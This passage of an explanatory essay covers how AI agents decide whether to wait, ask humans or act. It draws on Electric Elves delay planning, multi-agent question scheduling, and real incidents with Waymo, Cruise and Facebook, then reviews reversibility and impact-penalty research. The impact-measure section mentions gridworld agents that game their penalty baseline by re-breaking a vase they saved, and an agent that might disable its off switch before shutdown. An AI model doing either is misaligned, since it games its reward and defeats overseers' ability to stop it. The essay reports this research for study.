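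The third result is that any number of delays can be optimal, depending on the harm from waiting, the chance of a reply and the quality of the decisions. When the harm from waiting grows at an increasing rate, each delay also slows that growth, which makes the next delay less useful.

No strategy is best in every setting, and elaborate ones are often unnecessary. Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers and calculated the best strategy for each. In 70% of cases, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control, but it usually had fewer than eight steps. The best plan was generally to give the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there when the harm from delay grew very slowly, and to ask briefly and then act when it grew very fast. Longer plans were mostly useful when the harm grew at a rate between these extremes.

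### The second version in use

For the second version of Friday, the team used a Markov decision process, a standard planning method that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each and the chances of what follows, then computes the best action for every situation. Each meeting had about 2,800 situations, which differed in such details as the time, the user's location and earlier delays. The calculation included the disruption from moving a meeting, the time attendees would waste waiting, and the nuisance of contacting the user, which was greater for a phone message than for a box on her screen. It also included an infinite penalty for delaying the same meeting a fourth time, which ruled that out.

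Users could add their own prohibitions. Some forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and some forbade it to act without asking in some situations, such as when they were in their offices at meeting time. The planner first excluded any plan that broke a prohibition, then compared the expected values of the rest. A library could use such a prohibition to prevent publication without the trustees' approval, and let the agent calculate how long to hold and when to send a reminder.

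Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made half or more of those changes on its own. According to Scerri and colleagues, the new version never repeated the serious mistakes of the old one, and its typical error was to ask the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Some users adapted by arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday concluded that they were late and moved the meeting.

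This is encouraging, but it comes from researchers using their own software, with no comparison group. The second version also differed from the first in several ways, including explicit penalties for cancelling meetings, a cap on delays and a model of where users were likely to go, so we can't tell from the record how much the delay action contributed.

In the paper's figures, the delay adds little. Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of different strategies for two kinds of meeting and three user locations. For a small meeting with the user in her office, deciding alone was worth 14.8 and asking and waiting indefinitely was worth -277. Asking and then deciding was worth 41.9, and putting a delay between the two raised this only to 42.05. In the other five cases the delay lowered the value, sometimes only by 0.1 but once from 14.6 to 7.7. Nearly all the improvement over the first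 version's indefinite wait came from having the agent take the decision back.

The planner that ran the agents still began by delaying twice before it asked the user anything in four of the six cases. It used the time to reduce its own uncertainty, a benefit the simpler calculation leaves out. A delay can therefore be useful even if nobody replies, as long as the agent learns something from it.

### Why higher stakes can mean fewer questions

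An agent may have less need to ask when a mistake would be very serious. Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting and counted the situations in which Friday would ask the user under the resulting plan. As the penalty grew, the count rose at first and then fell. When the penalty was small, Friday could move the meeting without asking, since little would be lost if it was wrong. When the penalty was very large, Friday could be confident that it shouldn't move the meeting, so again it didn't need to ask. Friday was unsure enough for the user's answer to make a difference only in the middle range.

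The same pattern appeared when they varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, but the reason for the fall is less reassuring here. When the penalty was very high, Friday decided alone, even though its decisions were poor, because waiting for a user who might not reply was too risky. These figures count situations in a computed plan, not questions Friday actually asked. Still, they show how an agent that uses this calculation can end up making the most urgent decisions itself. A delay helps by relieving some of the urgency, and a prohibition is the safeguard when no delay is available.

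### Several agents, one human

Friday had one user to consult, but people now run several AI agents at once, so each question competes with the others for the same person's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) studies this problem. Its running example is a procurement manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. One agent doesn't know the longest delivery time the manager will accept. The answer may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it.

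In each period, an agent can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, but not both. It can also submit a question, which stays pending while the agent carries on. If a search succeeds before the manager replies, the agent withdraws the question. The manager has a fixed probability of being available in each period and answers at most one question at a time. The model penalizes each period in which a task is unfinished, each search, each question submitted and each answer.

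In this model, an agent with other work to do may have reason to ask sooner. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a search costs 0.1, the other three costs are each 1, and the manager is available half the time. If there is an even chance that the records hold the answer, an agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. If the agent has one unit of other work, it should ask immediately, because it can do that work while the manager replies. The probability that the manager must answer then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. So an agent that asks more questions isn't necessarily wasting anyone's time.

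An agent should also sometimes go on searching after it has asked. If its other work is finished and the manager is away, another search pays when:

q × (η + w/a) > c

Here q is the chance that the search succeeds, η is the cost of an answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the manager's availability and c is the cost of the search. A successful search spares the manager from answering and avoids an expected wait of 1/a periods. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the answer, so q falls and the agent eventually stops searching.

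When several agents have questions for a manager, scoring each task separately can't always put the questions in the right order. Wang and colleagues describe an urgent task A, whose answer is probably in the records, and a less urgent task B, whose answer probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the manager should answer A's question first. If a third task arrives that only she can settle, she should answer B's question first while A's agent searches the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave her free for the third task.

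Finding the best plan for a large group of tasks takes too long, so the paper proposes an approximation that calculates exactly how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, its loss was on average 0.07% above the optimum and at most 1.87% above. Its loss was on average 18 to 31% lower than that of three simple rules: always asking the most urgent question, asking in random order, and searching once before asking.

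In a smaller trial, a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carried out the procurement tasks with a scripted human. The agents made no mistakes, so the trial compared only the timing of their questions. When the human was seldom available and searching was expensive, the new policy cost 11.2% less on average than one that ignored competition between tasks. But that average covers ten groups of tasks and has a standard deviation of 27.2%. The new policy also depends on good estimates, and when the estimate of the human's availability was 0.2 too low, it did slightly worse on average than the policy that ignored competition.

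The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. More importantly for the archive, each task loses the same amount in every period until it is finished, so the model has no sudden loss like the midnight deletion. While its question is pending, an agent can do work that doesn't depend on the answer, look for the answer, or wait. It can't act on a guess and redo the work if the guess is wrong, an extension the paper leaves to others. Wang and colleagues cite the work on Electric Elves, but their agents have no delay action.

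A novel case is also a special case of this model. The manager's preference exists before anyone asks about it and may be on file. But if the trustees have never ruled on anything like the letters, the agent won't find a ruling however long it searches the records. When no search can succeed and the agents have no other work left, the human should first answer the question whose delay does the most harm per period. A good hold reduces that harm, so under this rule the held case goes to the back of the queue. In the paper's model, the queue is a fixed batch and every question eventually gets an answer. But a real board keeps receiving new business, so a safely sealed box of letters could wait for years unless the case has its own date for a ruling.

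### Asking first or correcting afterwards

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a language-model assistant with an ambiguous request should ask what the user means or just try something. Its method, REVOIR, builds on assistance games, the family of models that includes the off-switch game.

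The assistant first lists several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts possible questions. For each question, it simulates the user's answer under each guess, revises the weights, and estimates how good its best action would then be. It asks a question if the expected result, minus the burden of asking and answering, is better than the expected result of acting at once. A question that would reduce the assistant's uncertainty without improving its action isn't worth asking. Many rival methods would still ask it, because they keep asking until their uncertainty falls below some level.

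Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions and on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. In the cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences when it could draw on examples of other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. On the factual questions, ordinary reasoning models asked very little and tended to ask less when set to reason for longer, so extra thinking time doesn't seem to improve their judgement about when to ask.

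In one version of the factual task, the conversation ended as soon as the assistant answered. In another, the user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR asked fewer questions in the second version and relied on corrections instead. In the comparison that counted both, it was the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell. This is sensible when the user can reject a mistaken paragraph. But if the archive agent publishes the letters and the trustees correct it a week later, the correction doesn't retrieve the copies people have already made. The value of acting first and inviting correction depends on whether the action can be undone, which REVOIR doesn't estimate separately.

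Language models simulated the users in these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how often real people would notice a mistake or bother to correct it. The method also assumes that the assistant and the user take turns, so nothing happens between a question and its reply, and waiting causes no loss. In the cooking tasks, the assistant had to ask all its questions before it began its physical plan. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that the method looks only one step ahead and isn't designed for freely mixing questions with actions that leave the task unfinished.

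Neither of the 2026 methods lets an agent take a provisional step on the disputed matter while its question is pending. In 2002, Scerri and colleagues had already named two extensions for future work that would help fill this gap. One would widen the delay action to include other "stop-gap actions", and the other would let an agent make a reversible decision that the user could later overturn.

An archive agent would need parts of all three approaches. Before midnight it would suspend the routine, seal the letters and send the trustees its question. It would then keep cataloguing and search the minutes for any earlier decision about private correspondence. If it found that the trustees had approved the routine for exactly this purpose, it would withdraw the question, unseal the letters and let the routine run. If it found nothing and the week passed without a reply, it would weigh the drawbacks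 of waiting a second week against the chance that the trustees would use it to decide.

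## What does waiting cost, and who pays?

Before the archive agent extends its hold into a second week, it has to work out whom another week would affect and how. So far it has used a single number for the losses from waiting, but those losses are of several kinds, grow at different rates, and fall on different people.

The mildest harm from waiting is a benefit that arrives late. If the trustees approve publication in a week, readers get the letters a week later but lose nothing else. Missing the scholar's Thursday press deadline would be more serious, because that opportunity expires. MichaelA points out that delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually, but sometimes rules out the action and anything like it.

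Harm can also continue while everyone waits, as the heirs' distress does. Or suppose one of the letters clears a gardener of a theft his neighbours still blame him for. Each day the letters stay sealed prolongs his disgrace, and the agent can't help him without breaking the seal.

Waiting also affects people who have no stake in the ruling and never agreed to wait for it. When the agent suspends the clean-up routine, it stops every deletion, not just that of the letters. The library may have promised other donors that it would erase their expired files that night. These donors gain nothing from the delay, whereas the scholar and the heirs at least get a hearing after their week of waiting.

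Bystanders can suffer any of the other three losses, so the agent shouldn't count the same loss twice. It should still record who bears each one, because a total hides that. With a perfect ruling, the most the agent should accept losing by waiting was 4. Suppose that holding everything for a week loses 3 for the scholar, the heirs and the trustees, and 2 more for the other donors. The total of 5 is over the limit, so publishing seems better than holding everything. If the agent instead exempts the one folder and lets the routine run on everything else, the total falls back to 3. The loss from waiting therefore depends partly on how narrowly the agent draws the hold.

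Requiring every bystander's consent would rule out almost all holds, and people impose small delays on strangers all the time, as when road crews close a lane. It seems more workable to make the agent look for a hold that spares bystanders, and to treat serious harm to one of them as a reason against holding even when the hold would do more good than harm overall.

### How the loss grows

Suppose publication depends on the scholar's grant, and each day there is a 5% chance that the funder withdraws it. Holding for a perfect ruling was worth 8, all of which came from publishing when publication was right. After T days it is worth:

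8 × 0.95^T

Publishing at once is worth 4, so holding and publishing are equally good when 0.95^T = 0.5, which gives T = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5 days. A one-week hold is comfortably better than publishing at once, and a two-week hold is slightly worse. If the trustees' ruling is wrong one time in five, the hold starts at 5.6 instead of 8 and the break-even delay falls to about 6.6 days, just short of the week the trustees need.

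The table compares this fading chance with a steady loss of 0.4 a day, an accelerating loss of 0.04 × T², and a cliff on day 10, when the only willing publisher closes its list and the hold loses all its value.

| Shape of the loss | Lost by day 3 | Lost by day 7 | Lost by day 14 | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.6 | Day 10 |
| Accelerating | 0.4 | 2.0 | 7.8 | Day 10 |
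| Cliff on day 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | Day 10 |
| Chance fading by 5% a day | 1.1 | 2.4 | 4.1 | Day 13.5 |

The first three have the same break-even delay but call for different behaviour. Suppose the trustees promise a ruling on day 9 and deliver it on day 11. The loss over those two days is 0.8 if it is steady, 1.6 if it is accelerating, and 8 if there is a cliff. With a cliff, the agent can use the early days freely but should ask for the ruling well before the deadline, because trustees are often late. With a fading chance, the loss is greatest on the first day, so the agent gains most by sending its question promptly.

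The falling chance that the grant survives also creates a problem if the trustees keep adjourning. Suppose they promise a ruling in 13 days. The hold is worth 4.1, slightly more than publishing, so the agent waits. On day 13 they adjourn for another 13 days. If the grant is still in place, the agent faces the same choice as on the first night, so it waits again, and it does the same after the next adjournment. The chance that the grant survives all 39 days is less than one in seven. Each decision to wait was correct given what the agent believed at the time, but the agent would have published at once if it had expected to wait 39 days. It therefore needs an estimate of the whole delay, including likely adjournments, or a time limit that someone sets in advance.

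### Many copies, one queue

These calculations treat each hold as if it were the only one. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of driverless taxis came to dark traffic lights that same evening.

The taxis belonged to Waymo, a unit of Alphabet. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The company set up these checks in its early days "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply.

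In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the car manually in the rest. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city transport agency's response, reports 829 Waymo cars in the affected area, which works out to almost two stops per car. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of a later hearing, instead reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it counts stops as cars. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

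Much of the loss fell on people who were neither Waymo's customers nor its staff. SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle for 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., so the suspension did not immediately clear the streets.

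A car that stops in a junction can still move later, but until then it blocks the lane for everyone else. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and the internet, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that operators may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car as independent. Waiting can also leave a car unable to resume. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, describes how Waymos idling in holiday gridlock in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours.

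Waymo's staff only had to confirm that a junction was safe to cross, which is a question of fact. Questions of value can pile up in the same way, especially in novel cases, because a new kind of event often reaches every copy of a system at once. Staff who can handle an ordinary day's questions may then face a month's worth in an hour.

The same thing could happen to the archive agent if it ran in a hundred archives that each held a dead donor's letters. If one legal office ruled on all the cases at a rate of five a week, the last archive would wait twenty weeks. If the chance to publish fell by 5% a day at every archive, only nine cases would get a ruling before the break-even delay of 13.5 days. But each agent would calculate as if its case were the only one, expect an answer within days, and decide to hold.

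More staff would help. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the federal government should make sure operators have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. But backup staff would have little to do on most days, so a company has an incentive to hire too few, particularly when strangers bear much of the loss.

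A cheaper remedy is to answer the common question once. Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars at dark signals need not contact remote staff (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The hundred archives could similarly ask for one ruling on dead donors' private letters and send back only the boxes that differ in some important way. This removes most of the queue, but one mistaken answer then affects every copy, and the answer covers only the event that prompted it. In November 2026, Waymo again paused its San Francisco service, this time because its cars could not get through flooded streets and had caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

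### When the fallback does the harm

Stranded robotaxis had annoyed people in San Francisco long before the power cut. One way to avoid stranding a car is to have it pull over by itself. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, pulled over by itself while a pedestrian was trapped underneath.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence. A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, but struck her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped when it detected a slipping wheel, without recognising that a person was trapped. If it hadn't detected the slip, it might have gone on for up to 100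 feet.

The car was pulling over to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that, despite the name, this doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk. Moving a damaged car out of traffic is usually sensible because another vehicle might hit it, but that reasoning assumes nobody is under the car. Here someone was, and the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Before an agent uses a fallback because it is safe on average, it should check that the conditions that make it safe are present.

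In this case a short wait might have prevented the dragging. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. They had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet, and could see and hear what followed. Keeping the car still for those few seconds, and for however long the staff needed to understand a slightly delayed video, would have held up some traffic. Koopman thinks a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision is justified even under public pressure to keep roads clear. He suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced the design.

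Koopman's account relies on two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned, one of them heavily redacted, and he advises readers to assume that both show the company in the best possible light. The basic sequence still seems clear, and it complicates the lesson of the power cut. The length of a hold has to depend on what the system would do when the hold ends. A designer who looks only at the Waymo stoppages would shorten the wait everywhere, including after a collision, when a few more seconds can matter most.

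### A week out of twenty days

A hold that seems easy to undo can also do lasting damage. A social network can lower a story's ranking and later restore it by changing a setting, but it can't undo the days when fewer readers saw the story.

On 14 October 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, the *New York Post* published a story about Hunter Biden, son of the candidate Joe Biden, based on the contents of a laptop. Facebook reduced the story's spread while it waited for outside fact-checkers. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Election Interference* (2024), Facebook demoted the story by 50% for a week, during which more than 30 million Americans voted. An internal message that morning gave the time left as "482 hours to first polls close", so the hold covered about 35% of it. The hold also covered the story's first week, when news usually attracts the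 most attention.

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook's parent company, wrote in a letter to the committee's chairman (Meta, 2024) that the FBI had warned the company of a possible Russian disinformation operation about the Biden family. He said it had since become clear that the story was not Russian disinformation, and that "in retrospect, we shouldn't have demoted the story". He added that Meta no longer demotes items in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers.

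Facebook had a reasonable case for its original decision. In 2016, hackers had stolen emails from Hillary Clinton's side and leaked them during the campaign. Platformer's *The platforms spy a hack-and-leak*, written when the *Post* story appeared, describes how the platforms had prepared for a repeat, in which somebody steals material, alters it and releases it to influence voters. The laptop story looked like that. If it had been a forgery and Facebook had left it alone, it would have spread during the same days, and a correction after the election would have come too late. Partially demoting the story was milder than blocking links to it, as Twitter did. Facebook had no neutral option, and the story's proving genuine doesn't show that the decision was unreasonable given what the company knew.

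The committee says that the FBI had authenticated the laptop almost a year earlier and withheld this from the companies. Facebook staff suggested checking with the FBI that morning, and the company's lawyers contacted the bureau. If the committee is right, the FBI could have settled the laptop's authenticity in minutes, and the delay lasted a week because Facebook didn't get an answer from it. The committee's report is partisan, written by its Republican majority's staff and published days before the next presidential election, and Zuckerberg was writing to a committee that had been investigating his company. Both sources are better evidence of what Facebook did than of how the demotion affected the vote.

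That effect is hard to establish. The committee says the FBI's actions unquestionably influenced the election, and cites a Media Research Center poll in which 9.4% of Biden voters would supposedly have abandoned him if they had been fully aware of the scandal. But the poll doesn't show how many people missed the story because Facebook ranked it lower. The Economist judged at the time, in *Social media's struggle with self-censorship*, that burying or blocking the story had failed to stop people reading it.

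Dropping temporary demotion ended this harm from waiting but left readers more exposed to false stories during a check. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme in favour of Community Notes, in which users add context to posts. Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman, complains in a letter (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026) that these notes don't slow the spread of the posts they correct, whereas Meta used to remove or demote flagged content. Mullin is a party to the dispute, but he identifies who now bears the loss, namely anyone who reads a false post before the note appears.

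### Is the wait worse than the mistake?

Defenders of holding can reply that a late taxi is better than a crash, and that a week of lower ranking may do less harm than a successful forgery. They are often right, especially about acts that nobody can undo, such as publishing the letters. Still, the reply compares one hold with one mistake, and a system may hold thousands of times for each mistake it prevents. On average, a policy of holding pays when:

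r × H > c

Here r is the share of holds in which the ruling prevents a wrong act, H is the average harm of such an act, and c is the average cost of waiting, including the cost to bystanders. In the archive, r is 0.2 and H is 20, so the limit is 4. If rulings prevented a wrong act in only 1% of holds, the limit would be 0.2.

Nobody outside Waymo can fill in this formula for the power cut. The most important missing number is how often remote staff told a car that it had misread a junction. The car drove on after 96% of stoppages, but that figure doesn't separate the cars that staff corrected from those they confirmed were right. The formula also needs the length of every stop, including those under two minutes, and what happened to the people stuck behind it, especially the patient waiting for the ambulance. SFCTA reports that at the hearing Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars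 had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car. SFMTA says that the city agency's own figures are also incomplete because staff put emergency work before record-keeping, and that it can be hard to separate the harm done by stranded cars from the harm done by the power cut.

To judge Facebook's policy, it would help to know how many of the stories the company demoted while waiting turned out to be false, and about how far each would otherwise have spread. The policy might have been worth keeping despite the laptop story if nine in ten were false, but probably not if only one in ten was.

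An archive agent could collect some of this evidence with little effort by recording, before each ruling, what it would have done on its own. If the trustees decide differently in 10 of 50 cases, holding has changed the outcome in 20% of them. That is only an estimate of r, because the trustees might have been wrong in some of the ten. The library would also have to ask the applicants, and anyone else involved, how the delay affected them, since the agent's log won't record that.

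Rare disasters are harder to measure. If one in 10,000 unchecked crossings at a dark signal ended in a serious crash, there would still be about an even chance of making 7,000 such crossings without a serious crash. So a clean record of that length can't show that the checks were unnecessary. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are even weaker evidence, because staff had confirmed some of them.

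## How can an agent tell whether an action can be undone?

The archive agent plans to seal the letters because an archivist could unseal them later. It can be fairly confident that a seal can be undone, but with an unfamiliar tool it would have to find out whether the tool's effects can be reversed.

Classical planning is a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from one state to another. In this field, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the earlier state. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition. By this definition, sealing the letters is reversible. Publishing them may be too, if the agent's description of the state covers only the library's server, because taking down the page puts every file back where it was. If the description also covers the copies on readers' computers, publishing is irreversible. Whether an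 action is reversible therefore depends on what the agent counts as part of the state.

Even with a good description of the state, the definition leaves out what undoing an action involves. Under it, an action counts as reversible whether the repair takes one keystroke or ten years of a paper conservator's work. The action still counts if only the agent has the password needed to undo it, or if undoing it would erase work that colleagues have done in the meantime.

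Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, add time and chance by treating reversibility as a matter of degree:

φ_K(s, a) = the highest probability, over all possible later courses of action, of returning to state s within K steps of taking action a

If K has no limit, an action is reversible when φ = 1 and irreversible when φ = 0. Suppose a backup company can recover a deleted folder in three days, and succeeds nine times in ten. The deletion's degree of reversibility is then 0 within one day and 0.9 within a week. Trustees who meet in a week can accept a three-day recovery, but perhaps not a one-in-ten chance of losing the letters.

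### Penalising lost options

Around 2018, researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, tried to avoid having to classify each action as reversible or irreversible. They used an impact measure, a formula that penalises an agent for changing what it or others could still achieve.

In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the motivating example is an agent that has to cross a room and will break a vase if it takes the shortest path. The reward covers only the crossing, so the agent has no reason to go round. They define the reachability of state y from state x as:

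R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γ^N

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γ is a discount of at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

A simple penalty would be 1 - R(current state; baseline state), where the baseline is whatever state the designer wants to compare with. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking another ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

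d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) - R(s; x), 0)

In this formula, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, and x runs over all |S| possible states. The agent subtracts a multiple of d from its reward. A large enough reward can still justify an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in gridworlds, which are small simulated boards. In one, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents using relative reachability took the dish off the belt, because the starting state can't be reached again once the customer eats the sushi. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. When the baseline was the state the world would have been in if the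 agent had never acted, some agents lifted the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

They fixed this by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, then simulating what follows in both cases. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided both mistakes. It also led the agent to push a box to a spot from which the agent could still move it, whereas the simpler penalty let the agent wedge the box in a corner.

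Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is the highest total reward the agent could still collect under the extra reward function i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent scales the penalty to the size of the Q values, then maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times the scaled penalty. The extra functions don't have to resemble what people want. The researchers generated them at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in one of the tests.

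The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent that expects a shutdown from disabling its off switch and keeping all its abilities. In five gridworld tests, including one with an off switch, attainable utility preservation achieved the best outcome every time, while relative reachability did so in three and an ordinary learning agent in two. But Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used their baseline and penalised gains, so the score is mainly evidence for those two design choices. Their successful planning agents had a perfect model of the small gridworlds.

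### What an impact measure would do with the letters

Suppose the letters can be in one of four states: sealed, released with names removed, released in full, or destroyed. From the sealed state the library can reach all four. After a redacted release it can still release the full text, but it can't recall what readers have copied. After a full release or a deletion, it can't change anything. Assume that either release takes the letters off the deletion list, ignore discounting, and let the comparison look past midnight. The penalties are:

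| Tonight's course | Options lost compared with now | Options lost compared with doing nothing | Options lost or gained compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Release with names removed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Release in full | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Holding is clearly best when the baseline is the current state. But if the baseline is what happens when the agent does nothing, it already includes the deletion, so the agent gets no penalty for allowing it. If the measure also penalises gains, holding gets a higher penalty than publishing everything, because it preserves three options that would otherwise have been lost at midnight.

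The researchers chose an inaction baseline so that agents wouldn't interfere in other people's business. But a holding action is deliberate interference, and suspending the clean-up routine is structurally the same as taking the sushi off the belt. Using tonight's state as the baseline would favour the hold, but also the rescue of expired files that the library promised other donors it would erase. Neither baseline records that the customer should get his sushi but the routine should not delete the letters. Krakovna and colleagues describe a related problem with a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes and the coffee spills anyway, so an agent at the wheel gets no penalty for spilling it on the seats.

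The averages also depend on how the programmer divides up the states. Listing ten redacted versions instead of one would change every number in the table except the zeros. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, but that would bring back some of the judgement the method was supposed to avoid.

Scale is a further obstacle. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which its inventors said was not practical beyond gridworlds. Attainable utility preservation avoids these comparisons but still has to learn a value function for each extra goal. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents by replacing those value functions with scores from separate overseers, which can be smaller models.

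### Learning from the order of events

An agent with a good model of its surroundings could work out what it can undo, but Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that agents in reinforcement learning usually don't have one. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute that an agent can learn from experience. If two events always come in the same order, the change from the first to the second is probably hard to reverse. For example, people see whole glasses before broken ones and almost never the other way round.

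Their system takes pairs of observations from the agent's past, shuffles them, and trains a neural network to predict which came first. The network's output, ψ(x, y), is the estimated probability that y comes after x when both occur. The estimated reversibility of action a in state s is the average of ψ(s′, s), the estimated probability that the old state comes after the new one, over the states s′ that the action can lead to.

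Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that this estimate is at least half the true probability of returning, for an agent that keeps behaving as it did when it collected the data. An estimate of 0.02 therefore means that such an agent returns at most 4% of the time. But an agent that behaved differently might find a way back. To rule that out for undo sequences of up to K steps, the estimate must be below ρ^K/2, where ρ is the lowest probability with which the agent takes any available action. If ρ is 0.1 and the undo takes three steps, the estimate must be below 0.0005, and a neural network's estimates are unlikely to be that precise.

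The paper uses the estimate in two ways. The first penalizes transitions that look irreversible, which helped agents explore Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player can push a crate into a corner and never get it out. The second blocks any action whose estimated reversibility is too low and samples another until one passes. The researchers report that, in simple synthetic tasks, the second method produced agents that never failed and caused no side effects, even without access to the reward.

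The order of past events in an archive could mislead an agent about which actions can be undone. If staff have sealed files but never unsealed one, sealing looks irreversible, even though anyone with the right permissions could lift the seal. Publishing looks reversible if staff often publish pages and take them down again, at least to an agent that sees only the server and not the copies readers may have saved. The record is also likely to contain few relevant events when a case is new.

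Later researchers adapted this method. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a similar classifier to decide when a learning agent should call for help. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the original method for looking only a fixed number of steps ahead and applying one threshold everywhere, and adds an explicit step that rolls the agent back. The problem is still open, and researchers are building new tests, such as *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), for agents that have to learn without anyone resetting their surroundings.

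### Labelling the tools

Language-model agents act mostly through software tools with names, documentation and a fixed set of inputs. Their designers can therefore label each tool in advance to show whether its actions can be undone, rather than learning this from accidents.

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into four classes. "Idempotent" actions change nothing in the world, such as reading a file, though programmers normally use the word for actions that have no further effect when repeated. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file, which can be undone by deleting it. Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee. Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one that would be prohibitively expensive.

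An action is reversible if the affected state can be returned to what it was, and compensable if its effects can be made up for without restoring the earlier state. Database engineers have worked with compensation since at least 1987, when Garcia-Molina and Salem described "sagas", which break a long job into steps and pair each step with a compensating action. If a system books a flight and then fails to book a hotel, for example, it works backwards through the completed steps and cancels the flight. In SagaLLM, a 2025 system, a language model writes the compensating actions when it plans the job. The archive might compensate for publication with a retraction and an apology to the heirs, who might reasonably not accept it.

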